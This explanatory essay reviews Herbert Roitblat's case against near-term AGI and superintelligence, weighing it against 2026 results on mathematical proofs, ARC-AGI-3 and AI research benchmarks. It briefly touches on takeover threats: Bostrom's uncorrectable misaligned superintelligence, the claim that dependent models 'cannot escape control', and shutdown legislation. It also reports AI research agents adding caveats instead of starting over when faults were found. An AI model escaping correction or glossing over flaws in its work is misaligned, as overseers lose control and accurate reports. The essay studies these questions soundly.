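# Herbert Roitblat's case against near-term artificial general intelligence and runaway superintelligence

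## Who Roitblat is and which predictions he disputes

Herbert Roitblat is a cognitive scientist and data scientist who writes about what artificial intelligence can and cannot do. He holds that a machine with the full breadth of human intelligence is possible but not near, because today's systems only solve problems that people have already structured. He considers fears of a runaway superintelligence unfounded for the same reason. Roitblat set out this case in his book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (MIT Press, October 2020) and returned to it in essays and papers up to February 2025, so these texts do not cover the AI systems of 2026.

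### Career and writings

Some of Roitblat's scientific work was on dolphins. *Scientific Contributions of the US Navy Marine Mammal Program*, a Navy bibliography from NIWC Pacific, lists a 1994 paper he wrote with four others that modelled a dolphin's sonar with a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. A 2006 study he co-wrote helps explain why recognising objects by sonar is hard. Echoes from different sides of one object can differ more than echoes from two different objects.

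Roitblat's interest in language began some time in the late 1980s when, as Roitblat (2024) recounts in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, he noticed that his dictionary gave 82 definitions of "strike". Different phrases, such as "the boy" and "the youth", can also mean nearly the same thing. He concluded that words and ideas are only loosely connected, and much of his later writing about language models builds on that conclusion.

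Roitblat became a data scientist. The biographical note to *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, an essay he adapted from the book, lists him as Principal Data Scientist at Mimecast, an email security company. EDRM, an organisation for people who search electronic files for legal evidence, devoted a podcast episode to the book, *John, Tom and Dr. J discuss AI with Herb Roitblat*.

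Psychology still supplies many of his arguments. In *Building artificial intelligence*, a July 2021 essay for the technology site TechTalks, he disputed a claim by researchers at the AI company DeepMind that maximising reward is enough to produce general intelligence. He likened them to B.F. Skinner, the psychologist who tried to explain all behaviour, including speech, by reward. Skinner's pigeons learned to peck a lighted disc for grain. But a pigeon in a dark box will peck a lighted disc even when no grain follows, so the experimenters had, without knowing it, picked an action the bird already favoured. Roitblat looks for the same kind of lucky choice in what AI designers put in before the learning began.

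Roitblat applies the argument to chatbots in two papers. The first, a 2024 essay, is about what a machine would need to understand language. In the second, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he argues that language models cannot become generally intelligent because they rely too heavily on human work, a reliance he calls "anthropogenic debt".

### Terms and forecasts

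Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the common name for a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Goertzel wanted to distinguish such a machine from "narrow" AI, which shows intelligence only in its own domain.

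Roitblat takes his standard for AGI from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in a speech published in 1958 that the problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". An AGI in Roitblat's sense must cover that whole range, and it must find each problem, frame it, solve it and check the answer itself.

Other people use a less demanding definition of AGI. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI would arrive within five years. He defined it as software that does very well on a set of tests, perhaps 8% better than most people. Roitblat replied that Huang had "defined the problem of general intelligence out of existence". A forecaster who uses Huang's definition and a sceptic who uses Roitblat's could both turn out to be right.

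A superintelligence is a machine that goes beyond AGI, far surpassing the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. The mathematician I.J. Good described one in 1965, calling it an "ultraintelligent machine", and many people trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to him. In this supposed runaway process, machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. The singularity is the predicted point after which machine-driven change outruns human understanding.

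The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularize the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045. He kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. Kurzweil admits there are dangers, but he is mainly hopeful and expects people to merge with their machines and live far longer. *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) cites his 2013 talk "Immortality by 2045".

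In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried mainly about what would happen if a superintelligent machine were built, and he gave no date for its arrival. He argued that a superintelligence whose goals differed from human interests might gain enough power that nobody could correct it, and that humanity might not survive. People would therefore have to work out how to control it before they built it.

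By 2025 Roitblat had newer forecasts to answer. He lists statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and a public countdown by Alan Thompson that put 88% of the necessary capabilities already in place. He lists the alarms too:

- an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, with over 33,000 signatures, that asked for a temporary halt to the development of large language models;
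- a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war;
- a report for the US State Department that likened the risks of advanced AI to those of weapons of mass destruction;
- a California bill that would have made developers able to shut a model down completely, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

Roitblat's concern is practical. He thinks regulations based on a misunderstanding of the machines will either fail or do harm, and investments based on exaggeration will probably lose money.

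Others share Roitblat's doubts. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view" and Amodei said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, but many researchers regarded such talk as marketing. The forecasts have continued. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) recounts Amodei's warning that AI may outperform people at many important tasks in as little as a year or two. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations, and they study what might come after it.

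### Hedgehogs and a fox

Roitblat borrows an image from the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. AI researchers, in the words of the abstract to Roitblat's book, "have been building hedgehogs, when what we are after is a Fox". Combining specialized programs does not solve this problem. A system made up of a chess program, a translation program and a program for reading X-rays will do three jobs, but it will not identify a fourth that needs doing or work out how to begin on it.

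The image reflects a distinction between how many problems a machine can solve and how many types of problems it can solve. Roitblat points out that a pocket calculator can already solve a nearly infinite number of problems, yet nobody considers it generally intelligent.

Roitblat considers a language model another hedgehog, even though a single model can translate a letter, write a program and suggest a diagnosis, which makes it look more like a fox. He argues that people have worked out how to turn all of these tasks into one very broad task, paraphrasing the text the model learned from. On his account, the model succeeds when that text contains a pattern to paraphrase and fails otherwise. Much of his case depends on whether this description is accurate.

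### What he claims, and what he does not

Roitblat believes that machines could in principle think. He disagrees with the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a person who knows no Chinese could appear to hold a conversation in it by following a rule book for exchanging characters. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules, cannot grasp meaning. Roitblat calls this reasoning "arbitrary" because it reserves meaning for brains of a certain kind. He thinks understanding requires neither a biological brain nor consciousness.

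Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith defend a more recent version of the "never" position. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that no computer can model a system as complex as the human brain well enough to match it. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* was looking for the best book-length argument against imminent AI doom and chose theirs. Roitblat reaches a similar conclusion about the near future without relying on their claim about modeling the brain.

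Roitblat thinks current machines lack concepts. A concept, in his sense, works like a small theory that can be used to explain and predict things. To show why word statistics alone cannot do this, he gives the example of two sentences about a team that struggled through three quarters of a game, one ending "they had won" and the other "they had lost". A system that had seen only these two sentences, and that took a word's meaning from the words around it, would treat "won" and "lost" as near synonyms. Roitblat grants that a huge collection of text gives a model more chances to tell them apart, but he maintains that it would still be learning patterns of words. He leaves the question of how a machine might build real concepts to future research.

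Roitblat writes that neither current nor "foreseeable" generative models can reach AGI, and that getting there will take inventions and discoveries nobody has made. He also writes that such discoveries are very hard to predict, that progress may stall and then jump, and that only a small step may remain once the right insights arrive. But if nobody can tell when the insights will come, nobody can be sure that they are far off. His argument can support a narrower claim about timing, that the steady improvement of today's systems does not show AGI to be close.

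About catastrophe he is blunter. Better machines may change the jobs people do, Roitblat writes, but "There will be no robo-apocalypse."

Roitblat's optimism differs from Sam Altman's view that AGI is nearly here and will be good for everyone. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity" and that he expected it to be "hugely positive", a claim that Riemer and Peter (2026) dispute in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Altman is confident about what very capable machines will bring, while Roitblat's confidence comes largely from what machines cannot do. Evidence that machines had become more capable would therefore weaken Roitblat's optimism but not Altman's.

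Roitblat thinks the foreseeable risk from AI comes from the stupidity of the machines, together with people who misuse AI and people who are too quick to believe in what the machines can do.

### What changed between 2020 and 2025

Roitblat's core argument has hardly changed. In the book he described machine learning as three sets of numbers, for the inputs, the outputs and the model itself, and said that people choose the representation. He gives the same description in 2025. His opinion of language models has also stayed the same. Well before ChatGPT made them famous, he called them "plagiarists with a layer of abstraction" in an email to TechTalks for its review of the book, titled *Why AI can’t solve unknown problems* (2021).

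Roitblat has become less hopeful about a plan for building AGI. According to its abstract, the 2020 book provides "a roadmap for designing a generally intelligent fox". In the 2021 email, he blamed AI's flaws on its creators rather than on computers themselves, and expected those flaws to lessen with time. In 2025, he admitted that he has no full theory of general intelligence and that the discoveries it requires "may never be made". He still thinks AGI may be achievable.

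His statements about danger have also grown more careful. MIT Press described a robopocalypse as "neither imminent, nor likely" in its description of Roitblat's book, and the stronger wording in the abstract was that fears of the singularity are "completely unfounded". In 2024 he wrote only that machine understanding "will not lead inevitably to super-intelligence", which leaves open that it might. In his 2025 paper, he narrows his claims further, declining to debate AI's future risks directly and discussing only the current class of models. He judges these too basic and too dependent on people to pose the dangers that governments have in mind, a claim that can be tested against newer models.

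## His central argument: machines finish problems that people have structured

Roitblat claims that machines only solve problems people have already structured, and he bases this claim on a distinction between kinds of problem. He argues that the hard part is putting a problem into a form a computer can work on.

### Kinds of problem

Roitblat takes the idea of a well-structured problem from a 1973 paper by Herbert Simon. Such a problem has a starting state, a goal, a set of permitted moves and a definite test for whether a proposed solution works. Solving it means finding a sequence of moves from the start to the goal, so Roitblat also calls it a path problem. Chess is an example because the board shows the exact state of the game, the rules fix every legal move, and anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. The solver of a path problem can usually estimate how close it is to the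 goal, and Roitblat points out that most machine learning algorithms depend on that estimate.

An ill-structured problem lacks some of these parts. One of Roitblat's examples is climate change, which people could treat as a problem of removing carbon from the air, emitting less of it, or protecting places like Venice from the sea. Nobody can list the possible moves in advance or be sure afterwards that a measure worked. Roitblat admits that it may be too much to expect a machine to handle problems of this size. But people deal with small ill-structured problems every day, so he thinks a general intelligence should too.

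People solve an insight problem by finding a new way to represent it. Suppose a drawer holds black and brown socks in a ratio of five to four. How many socks must you take out to be certain of a matching pair? Many educated people start calculating with the ratio, which is irrelevant. The answer is three, because there are only two colours. Someone still working on the ratio is no closer to the answer after ten minutes than after one. Roitblat considers it typical of insight problems that progress is hard to see until the problem is nearly solved.

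### The mutilated checkerboard

Roitblat's fullest example is an old puzzle about dominoes. A checkerboard has 64 squares, 32 black and 32 red, and 32 dominoes can cover it, each covering two squares. If the red squares at two opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62?

One approach is to try arrangements one by one. There are over 12 million ways to cover the full board, so this is hopeless for a person, though a fast computer might manage it. The computer would eventually find that no arrangement covers the cut board, but it would have to start again for a larger board.

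The other approach uses colour. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one red one. Thirty-one dominoes must cover 31 black squares and 31 red ones. But the cut board has 32 black squares and 30 red ones, so no arrangement can work. The same argument rules out a solution for every board with an even number *n* of squares per side, because the dominoes would need *n*²/2 − 1 squares of each colour, and the cut board has *n*²/2 of one colour and *n*²/2 − 2 of the other.

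Roitblat borrows Craig Kaplan and Simon's 1990 comparison of such problems to looking for a diamond in a large, dark room. You can grope along the floor or look for the light switch. He writes that designers can build either strategy into a model, but that a model built for one cannot change to the other by itself.

The example also shows a difficulty with his categories. In the essay adapted from his book, Roitblat wrote that the solver of an insight problem receives no starting state, goal or set of moves, but the checkerboard puzzle supplies all three. It is a path problem for someone laying down dominoes and an insight problem for someone looking for the reason they never fit. So his categories describe the solver's approach at least as much as the problem, and a well-structured problem can still require an insight.

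### What people supply

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote in 2012 that machine learning consists of representation, evaluation and optimization. Representation is how the problem and its possible answers are written down. Evaluation is the measure used to compare answers, and optimization is the procedure for finding better ones. Roitblat argues that people supply the representation and the evaluation, and the machine does only the optimization.

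In a neural network, the optimization method is usually gradient descent, which changes the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L the error and η the step size. People choose the number of parameters, the step size and how to measure the error, and the machine repeats the calculation many times.

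Roitblat lists 17 human contributions to a language model:

- the training data, the training task and the way of turning words into numbers;
- the number and types of layers, how they connect, their activation functions (which set how strongly each unit responds), the number of attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) and the length of text the model can take in;
- the optimization method, the training regimen for each layer and the measures of progress;
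- the human feedback and the rules for adjusting the model in response to it;
- the choice of problems, the prompt, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

Roitblat lists only one contribution by the machine, which is adjusting parameters through gradient descent. The rest of the work, which people do, is the model's anthropogenic debt. He compares the model to a runner who drives to within a few feet of the end of a marathon and then walks across the finish line.

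A set of visual puzzles that Mikhail Bongard published in 1970 shows how much a machine's success can depend on the people who structure the problem. Each puzzle has two groups of six drawings, and the solver must state what all the drawings in one group share and all those in the other lack. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do passably on them, but he first turned the open question into a choice between two pictures and trained the network on a million images made from 24 basic shapes. Roitblat thinks most of the system's intelligence came from Kharagorgiev.

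He makes the same argument about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, go and the Japanese game shogi. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues offered it as an example of how much a simple reward can produce. In go, AlphaZero's only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game, and it discovered new opening sequences and surprising arrangements of stones. Roitblat replied in his TechTalks essay that a reward can only select among actions that somebody has already made available, and that the designers had supplied far more than a reward. They gave AlphaZero the rules, a tree of possible moves, a method for searching the tree, and a network that turns a board position into a probability for each move. The program did not have to learn that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it could not throw the board on the floor. Roitblat saw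 no evidence that it could learn Monopoly.

Roitblat sees a less obvious form of human help in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which compared a language model's diagnoses with those of two groups of physicians, one of which could consult the model. The researchers called the model's performance "standalone", but they had spent considerable time refining its prompt, while the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the trial really compared good prompts with poor ones. This criticism is reasonable, and giving the physicians the refined prompt would have tested it. His further conclusion, that the prompt writer provided the intelligence, goes too far. The prompt was "zero-shot", meaning that it gave instructions but no solved examples, and the model still had to diagnose each case.

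### Many problems or many types

Roitblat argues that a pocket calculator is not general, because all its sums are problems of one type. By the same reasoning, a program that plays chess and go does not become more general when it learns shogi. A general system would need to handle problems that are well structured, ill structured, underdetermined or fuzzy. It would also have to find and frame problems, choose its own goals, representations and methods, recognise what it does not know, and find it out.

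Roitblat gives no rule for counting types, however. He counts everything a language model does as one type, paraphrasing. With a broad enough description, one could also count everything a person does as one type, since all of it involves nerve cells sending signals. The calculator is clearly not general, but that example does not help much with a machine that falls between a calculator and a person.

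### Does the debt limit the machine?

AI researchers often describe deep networks, those with many layers, as learning their own representations. In a passage of his book quoted by TechTalks, Roitblat calls this "incorrect" because a network's structure determines which representations it can derive. That is true, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion. The structure limits what a network can represent, and training determines which of those representations it learns. AlphaZero's designers at DeepMind, for example, chose the space of possible games, and the program found new openings in that space that they had not known about or written into it.

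People also inherit most of their representations. Hardly anyone who uses the colouring argument invented it, and Roitblat describes deliberate thought as relying on "cognitive inventions". He credits backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train networks with many layers, to several people over time. He also grants that genes supply the actions from which evolution selects. Roitblat could answer that humanity made its inventions without an outside designer, while machines have yet to add any of their own. That would be a fair test, but it would be easier for a machine to pass than the one he applies when he counts every layer and activation function against it.

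The weakest step in the argument is the inference from how a machine was made to what it can do. Roitblat writes that models this dependent on people "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control, and cannot be generally intelligent". But people make most of the choices on his list before anyone uses the model. A chess program owes everything to its programmers and still beats them. The prompt and the choice of problem are more serious, because a machine that needs a person for these depends on people while it works. The runner in the marathon analogy, who drove most of the way, deserves no medal, but he still reached the finish line. Likewise, the help a machine received affects how much credit it deserves, but anyone worried about what it might do next should count what that help enables it to do.

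### The open problems of 2026

In 2025 Roitblat made a prediction that tests whether machines' reliance on people to structure problems matters. He wrote that current models could report insights that people had already published, but would not "be able to solve insight problems for which there is no known answer". Mathematics has many such problems, and AI models solved a large number of them in 2026.

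In May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and said it was innovative because it drew on a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems that are too hard to solve exactly, even doing slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for doing so would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof includes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

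Aaronson (2026) published in *The Mathocalypse* the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it. But she reported that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the "long code" and the "short code" she compared it with. A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that checking a few symbols reveals a lot about the whole. Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code.

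The statement of the conjecture contains no such code, so something had to come up with it, much as someone had to think of colour in the checkerboard puzzle. The October results also included a method for multiplying matrices in about *n*^(9/4) steps, which uses a completely different approach from the method that took about *n*^2.373.

In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes a conjecture that Bernhard Riemann left unproved in 1859. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Many readers learned of it from *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). In the title, Aaronson mocks "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models from 2021. Roitblat's phrase from that year, "plagiarists with a layer of abstraction", could be mocked in the same way.

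Roitblat's prediction failed for these later models. Strictly, it covered only the models of early 2025, but his reason for it, that adjusting parameters cannot produce a new way to represent a problem, was supposed to hold for foreseeable models as well. Brute force does not explain the results either. There are far too many possible proofs for a computer to try them all, so a prover needs some way to decide where to look.

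A better defence for Roitblat would be that machines are still finishing problems that people structured, only much harder ones than he expected. People posed these problems and stated them exactly, and a computer can check a proof. Proving a theorem is a well-structured problem by Simon's definition: the axioms are the start, the theorem is the goal, the rules of logic are the permitted moves, and the checker is the test. Aaronson writes that everyone in his field who cared about "solving crisply-stated problems" is now in the same position as his wife. Moshkovitz imagines a future that would be heavenly for mathematicians with creative ideas, which AI could help to check and carry out.

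This defence requires him to give up the claim about insight. It also doesn't account for the many smaller problems within a long proof, which the prover has to set for itself. He can still make the narrower claim that machines cannot yet choose a problem worth solving, or judge an answer when there is no checker, but mathematical proofs cannot test that claim.

### Work that no program can check

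In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it. They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data in tables have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

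The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers' own collaborators had expected less, and nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. Both papers were still bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had started with ideas much like those of the human authors, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly found faults that the human graders later found too, but the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started over.

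In Domingos's terms, the agents did badly at evaluation. They could not determine when they had answered the question or which criticisms mattered most. This supports Roitblat, as does the fact that people supplied the research questions. However, the sample was only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the tasks and failed in nearly all the same ways.

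Newer models still have this problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment on its own. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals with a clear winner. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same winner 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

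Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests. Each score is based on only 92 pairs and has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the results are a poor guide to which model judges best.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers could talk to each other and change their minds. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the team posted *TASTE*, doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would work.

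Results from other tests differ on which part of research is hard for AI. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), researchers gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and compared the agents' more than 90,000 proposals with papers published in those fields in 2026. The agents fell well short, but they had less trouble finding the directions a field would take than turning those directions into concrete approaches.

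Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This result best fits Roitblat's argument that machines finish problems people have structured. But most human researchers would probably also fail to improve on a leading scholar's questions. Hall and Myers also cite broader analyses according to which AI's "experimental research taste" already exceeds a human expert baseline.

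## Whether test scores can show general intelligence

Roitblat objects to treating any test score, however high, as evidence of general intelligence. He argues that a score shows only whether a machine got the answers right, while calling the machine generally intelligent is a claim about how it got them.

### Why passing is not proof

The reasoning he attacks has three steps:

- If a system is generally intelligent, it will pass the test.
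- The system passed the test.
- Therefore the system is generally intelligent.

Concluding that a system has general intelligence because it passes a test that a generally intelligent system would pass is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. The inference is invalid because something other than general intelligence might also produce a pass. Similarly, if Mickey stole the cookies, the jar will be empty, but an empty jar does not prove that Mickey was the thief. Roitblat also imagines two people who pass the bar exam with the same score, one by studying law and the other by memorizing the answers without learning any law.

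Roitblat thinks intelligence tests made for people are especially unsuitable for language models. Their designers assume that the test taker has human intelligence and look for signs of it that are easy to score, such as vocabulary. But a language model's designers decide its vocabulary, and its training text includes more practice questions than any student could memorize. Roitblat accepts benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers, when they test a task people want done, such as reading X-rays.

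He credits the argument to the philosopher Ned Block. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine whose programmers have listed every hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

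Such a list might contain 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block needs only a machine that is logically possible, because he is arguing about what the word "intelligence" means. But the size of the list matters to Roitblat's argument, which is about machines that exist, because none of them could work this way. Block also writes that if people built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own rather than its makers'. On this point, he does not support Roitblat's argument from anthropogenic debt.

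### Pronouns, drawings and coloured grids

Roitblat's first example is a test of common sense from 2011, the Winograd Schema Challenge. One of its sentences is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The test's designers thought that word statistics could not settle such cases. Roitblat replies that "feared" may be more strongly associated with councilmen, and "advocated" with demonstrators. Ten models had scored above 85% on a later version called WinoGrande, but the scores did not show what method any of them used. His explanation is possible, but he gives no evidence that these models relied on such associations.

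Roitblat has a clearer case in the Bongard problems, the puzzles with two groups of drawings. In *Solving Bongard Problems With Deep Learning*, Kharagorgiev (2018) explains how he simplified them. His program saw five drawings from each group and had to assign the remaining two. A neural network described each drawing by 1,050 yes-or-no features, and the program searched for one feature that separated the groups. He also let the program use the fact that the last two drawings belonged to different groups. It answered 47 of 232 problems and got 41 right.

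Kharagorgiev's program solved 87% of the problems it answered but only 18% of the whole set, and it never put a rule into words, as Bongard's original task required. Roitblat is right that this does not show a general ability to form concepts. But Kharagorgiev claimed success only on the simplified version, and the score on the whole set is enough to show the program's limits.

The third example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Roitblat imagines a way for a model to pass without reasoning. A program would generate every grid that fits the puzzle's constraints, and people would label the sensible ones with the rules those grids could illustrate. A model that learned the labels would only reproduce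 people's decisions.

A 30-by-30 grid in ten colours has 10^900 possible forms, so without very tight constraints this plan is as impractical as Block's machine. But developers do not need every grid, and ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a practical shortcut. A model generates new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, a new one will probably resemble one the model has already trained on.

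The foundation, which runs the tests, believes leading models had trained on ARC puzzles in some such way, whether or not their developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the puzzles' colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Roitblat was therefore right to distrust the scores. But models can take this shortcut without human labellers, so it does not support his suggestion that people supplied the reasoning.

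### Why he asks for extraordinary evidence

In his 2024 essay on machine understanding, Roitblat argues that anyone who credits a language model with thought has the burden of proof. Psychologists who study people or animals have to infer the causes of the behaviour they see. With language models, he says, the cause is already known. Training adjusts the model to predict the next word, so it contains only statistical relations between words. If those relations are enough to explain what the model writes, the explanation doesn't need to include thought, and showing otherwise would take "extraordinary evidence".

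Roitblat compares reasoning to electrical resistance. Resistance is defined as voltage divided by current, so it summarises those measurements but cannot explain them. Electrons can explain them because they exist separately from the measurements and have their own properties. In the same way, if "reasoning" just means a good score on reasoning tests, it cannot explain the score. To do that, it would have to be a process inside the model that researchers could identify separately from the score.

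Roitblat thinks mistakes reveal more than successes. He asked ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more, and it answered that they weigh the same, although a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. The familiar question compares a pound of each, and a Google search for one version of it gave 4,750 results. A search for his own version gave one result, posted after ChatGPT was trained. He concluded that the familiar wording had controlled the answer.

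People make this kind of mistake too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although Noah built the Ark. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use this example to argue that an isolated error does not show that a system cannot reason. The feathers answer shows that a familiar pattern misled ChatGPT once. To show that the model relied only on patterns, Roitblat would need many such failures and a reason to prefer his explanation of them.

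Grzankowski and colleagues also reply to the argument from training. The fact that a model predicts words rules out reasoning only if these are competing explanations of its output, and they may not be. A person's remark can be explained both by the activity of brain cells and by what the person was thinking. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction and a step in logic. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google similarly argues that predicting words well requires considerable knowledge of the world.

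The word-prediction explanation also fits whatever a model writes, right or wrong, so it does little to predict what the model will be able to do next. More specific explanations do better. Small changes to a problem should make a model fail if it has only matched superficial patterns, but not if it has a general ability. Grzankowski and colleagues defend only modest claims, such as that a model might have beliefs in an undemanding sense. Their argument lowers the burden of proof that Roitblat sets, but it does not show that any particular model reasons.

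### What a hidden test can show

Affirming the consequent is a mistake in a proof, but evidence can support a conclusion without proving it. Let H be the hypothesis that a model can work out new problems of a certain kind. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a pass on the odds of H:

P(H | pass) / P(not H | pass) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(pass | H) / P(pass | not H)]

Suppose a sceptic starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a model has some ability. If the test answers are public and a model that memorized them would pass just as often as one with the ability, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. If the problems are new and hidden, so that a model with the ability passes 90% of the time and one without it passes 1% of the time, a single pass multiplies the odds by 90 and makes them nearly even. Roitblat's demand for extraordinary evidence amounts to starting with low odds, and a result that is hard to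 explain without the ability can overcome them.

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles, was an attempt at a test like this. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what their actions do and what counts as winning. Roitblat says people supply these parts of a problem. The designers avoided words, numbers and similarities to existing games. They also kept 110 games private and made them unlike the 25 public ones.

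Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them completed. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. A model's score on a level is (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and *a* is the number the model took. The score is capped if the model needs fewer actions than the person. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1%, so blind trial and error scores badly.

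In March 2026 the best model scored 0.50%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores come from 55 of the private games. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two scores come from different effort settings, but at the same "max" setting Astra still scored 62.7% without the adapter and 98.6% with it.

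The adapter preserves the model's own work and gives no advice about the games, though Roitblat could still count it as more human help. An earlier setup, which researchers at Duke University built for particular public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize Foundation concluded that this kind of engineering does not carry over to unseen games, as Roitblat would expect. Astra's adapter, however, worked across the private set. Because human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago, 99.9% is the fairer figure to compare with their scores, although ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed with the standard setup too.

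Memorized answers are a very poor explanation of this result. Heavy practice on similar games is harder to rule out, because outsiders cannot inspect everything OpenAI used in training. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which the player has to discover, so they do not test how a model would handle a problem that nobody had structured. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

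### What would change his mind

Roitblat writes that no set of benchmarks could demonstrate general intelligence, because each has specific problems with known answers. He calls for experiments on how a model reached its result. As a precedent, he cites 1980s research into whether animals and people had learned particular associations or were using concepts. A useful experiment tests a case in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. For example, a model that has learned to add numbers column by column should be able to add numbers longer than any it has practised on, while a model that has memorized sums should not.

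There is already some evidence of how models play ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had both scored below 0.5%. ARC Prize also found that Astra had invented a compact notation for objects, positions and plans. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to handle navigation, combat and moving guards in a maze game, and checked its predictions against what happened.

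This evidence counts against Roitblat's claim that people have to supply the representation, since nobody gave Astra the notation. But it is incomplete, because written notes may leave out part of what determines a move and ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. Astra's process is therefore least visible in the runs with the best scores.

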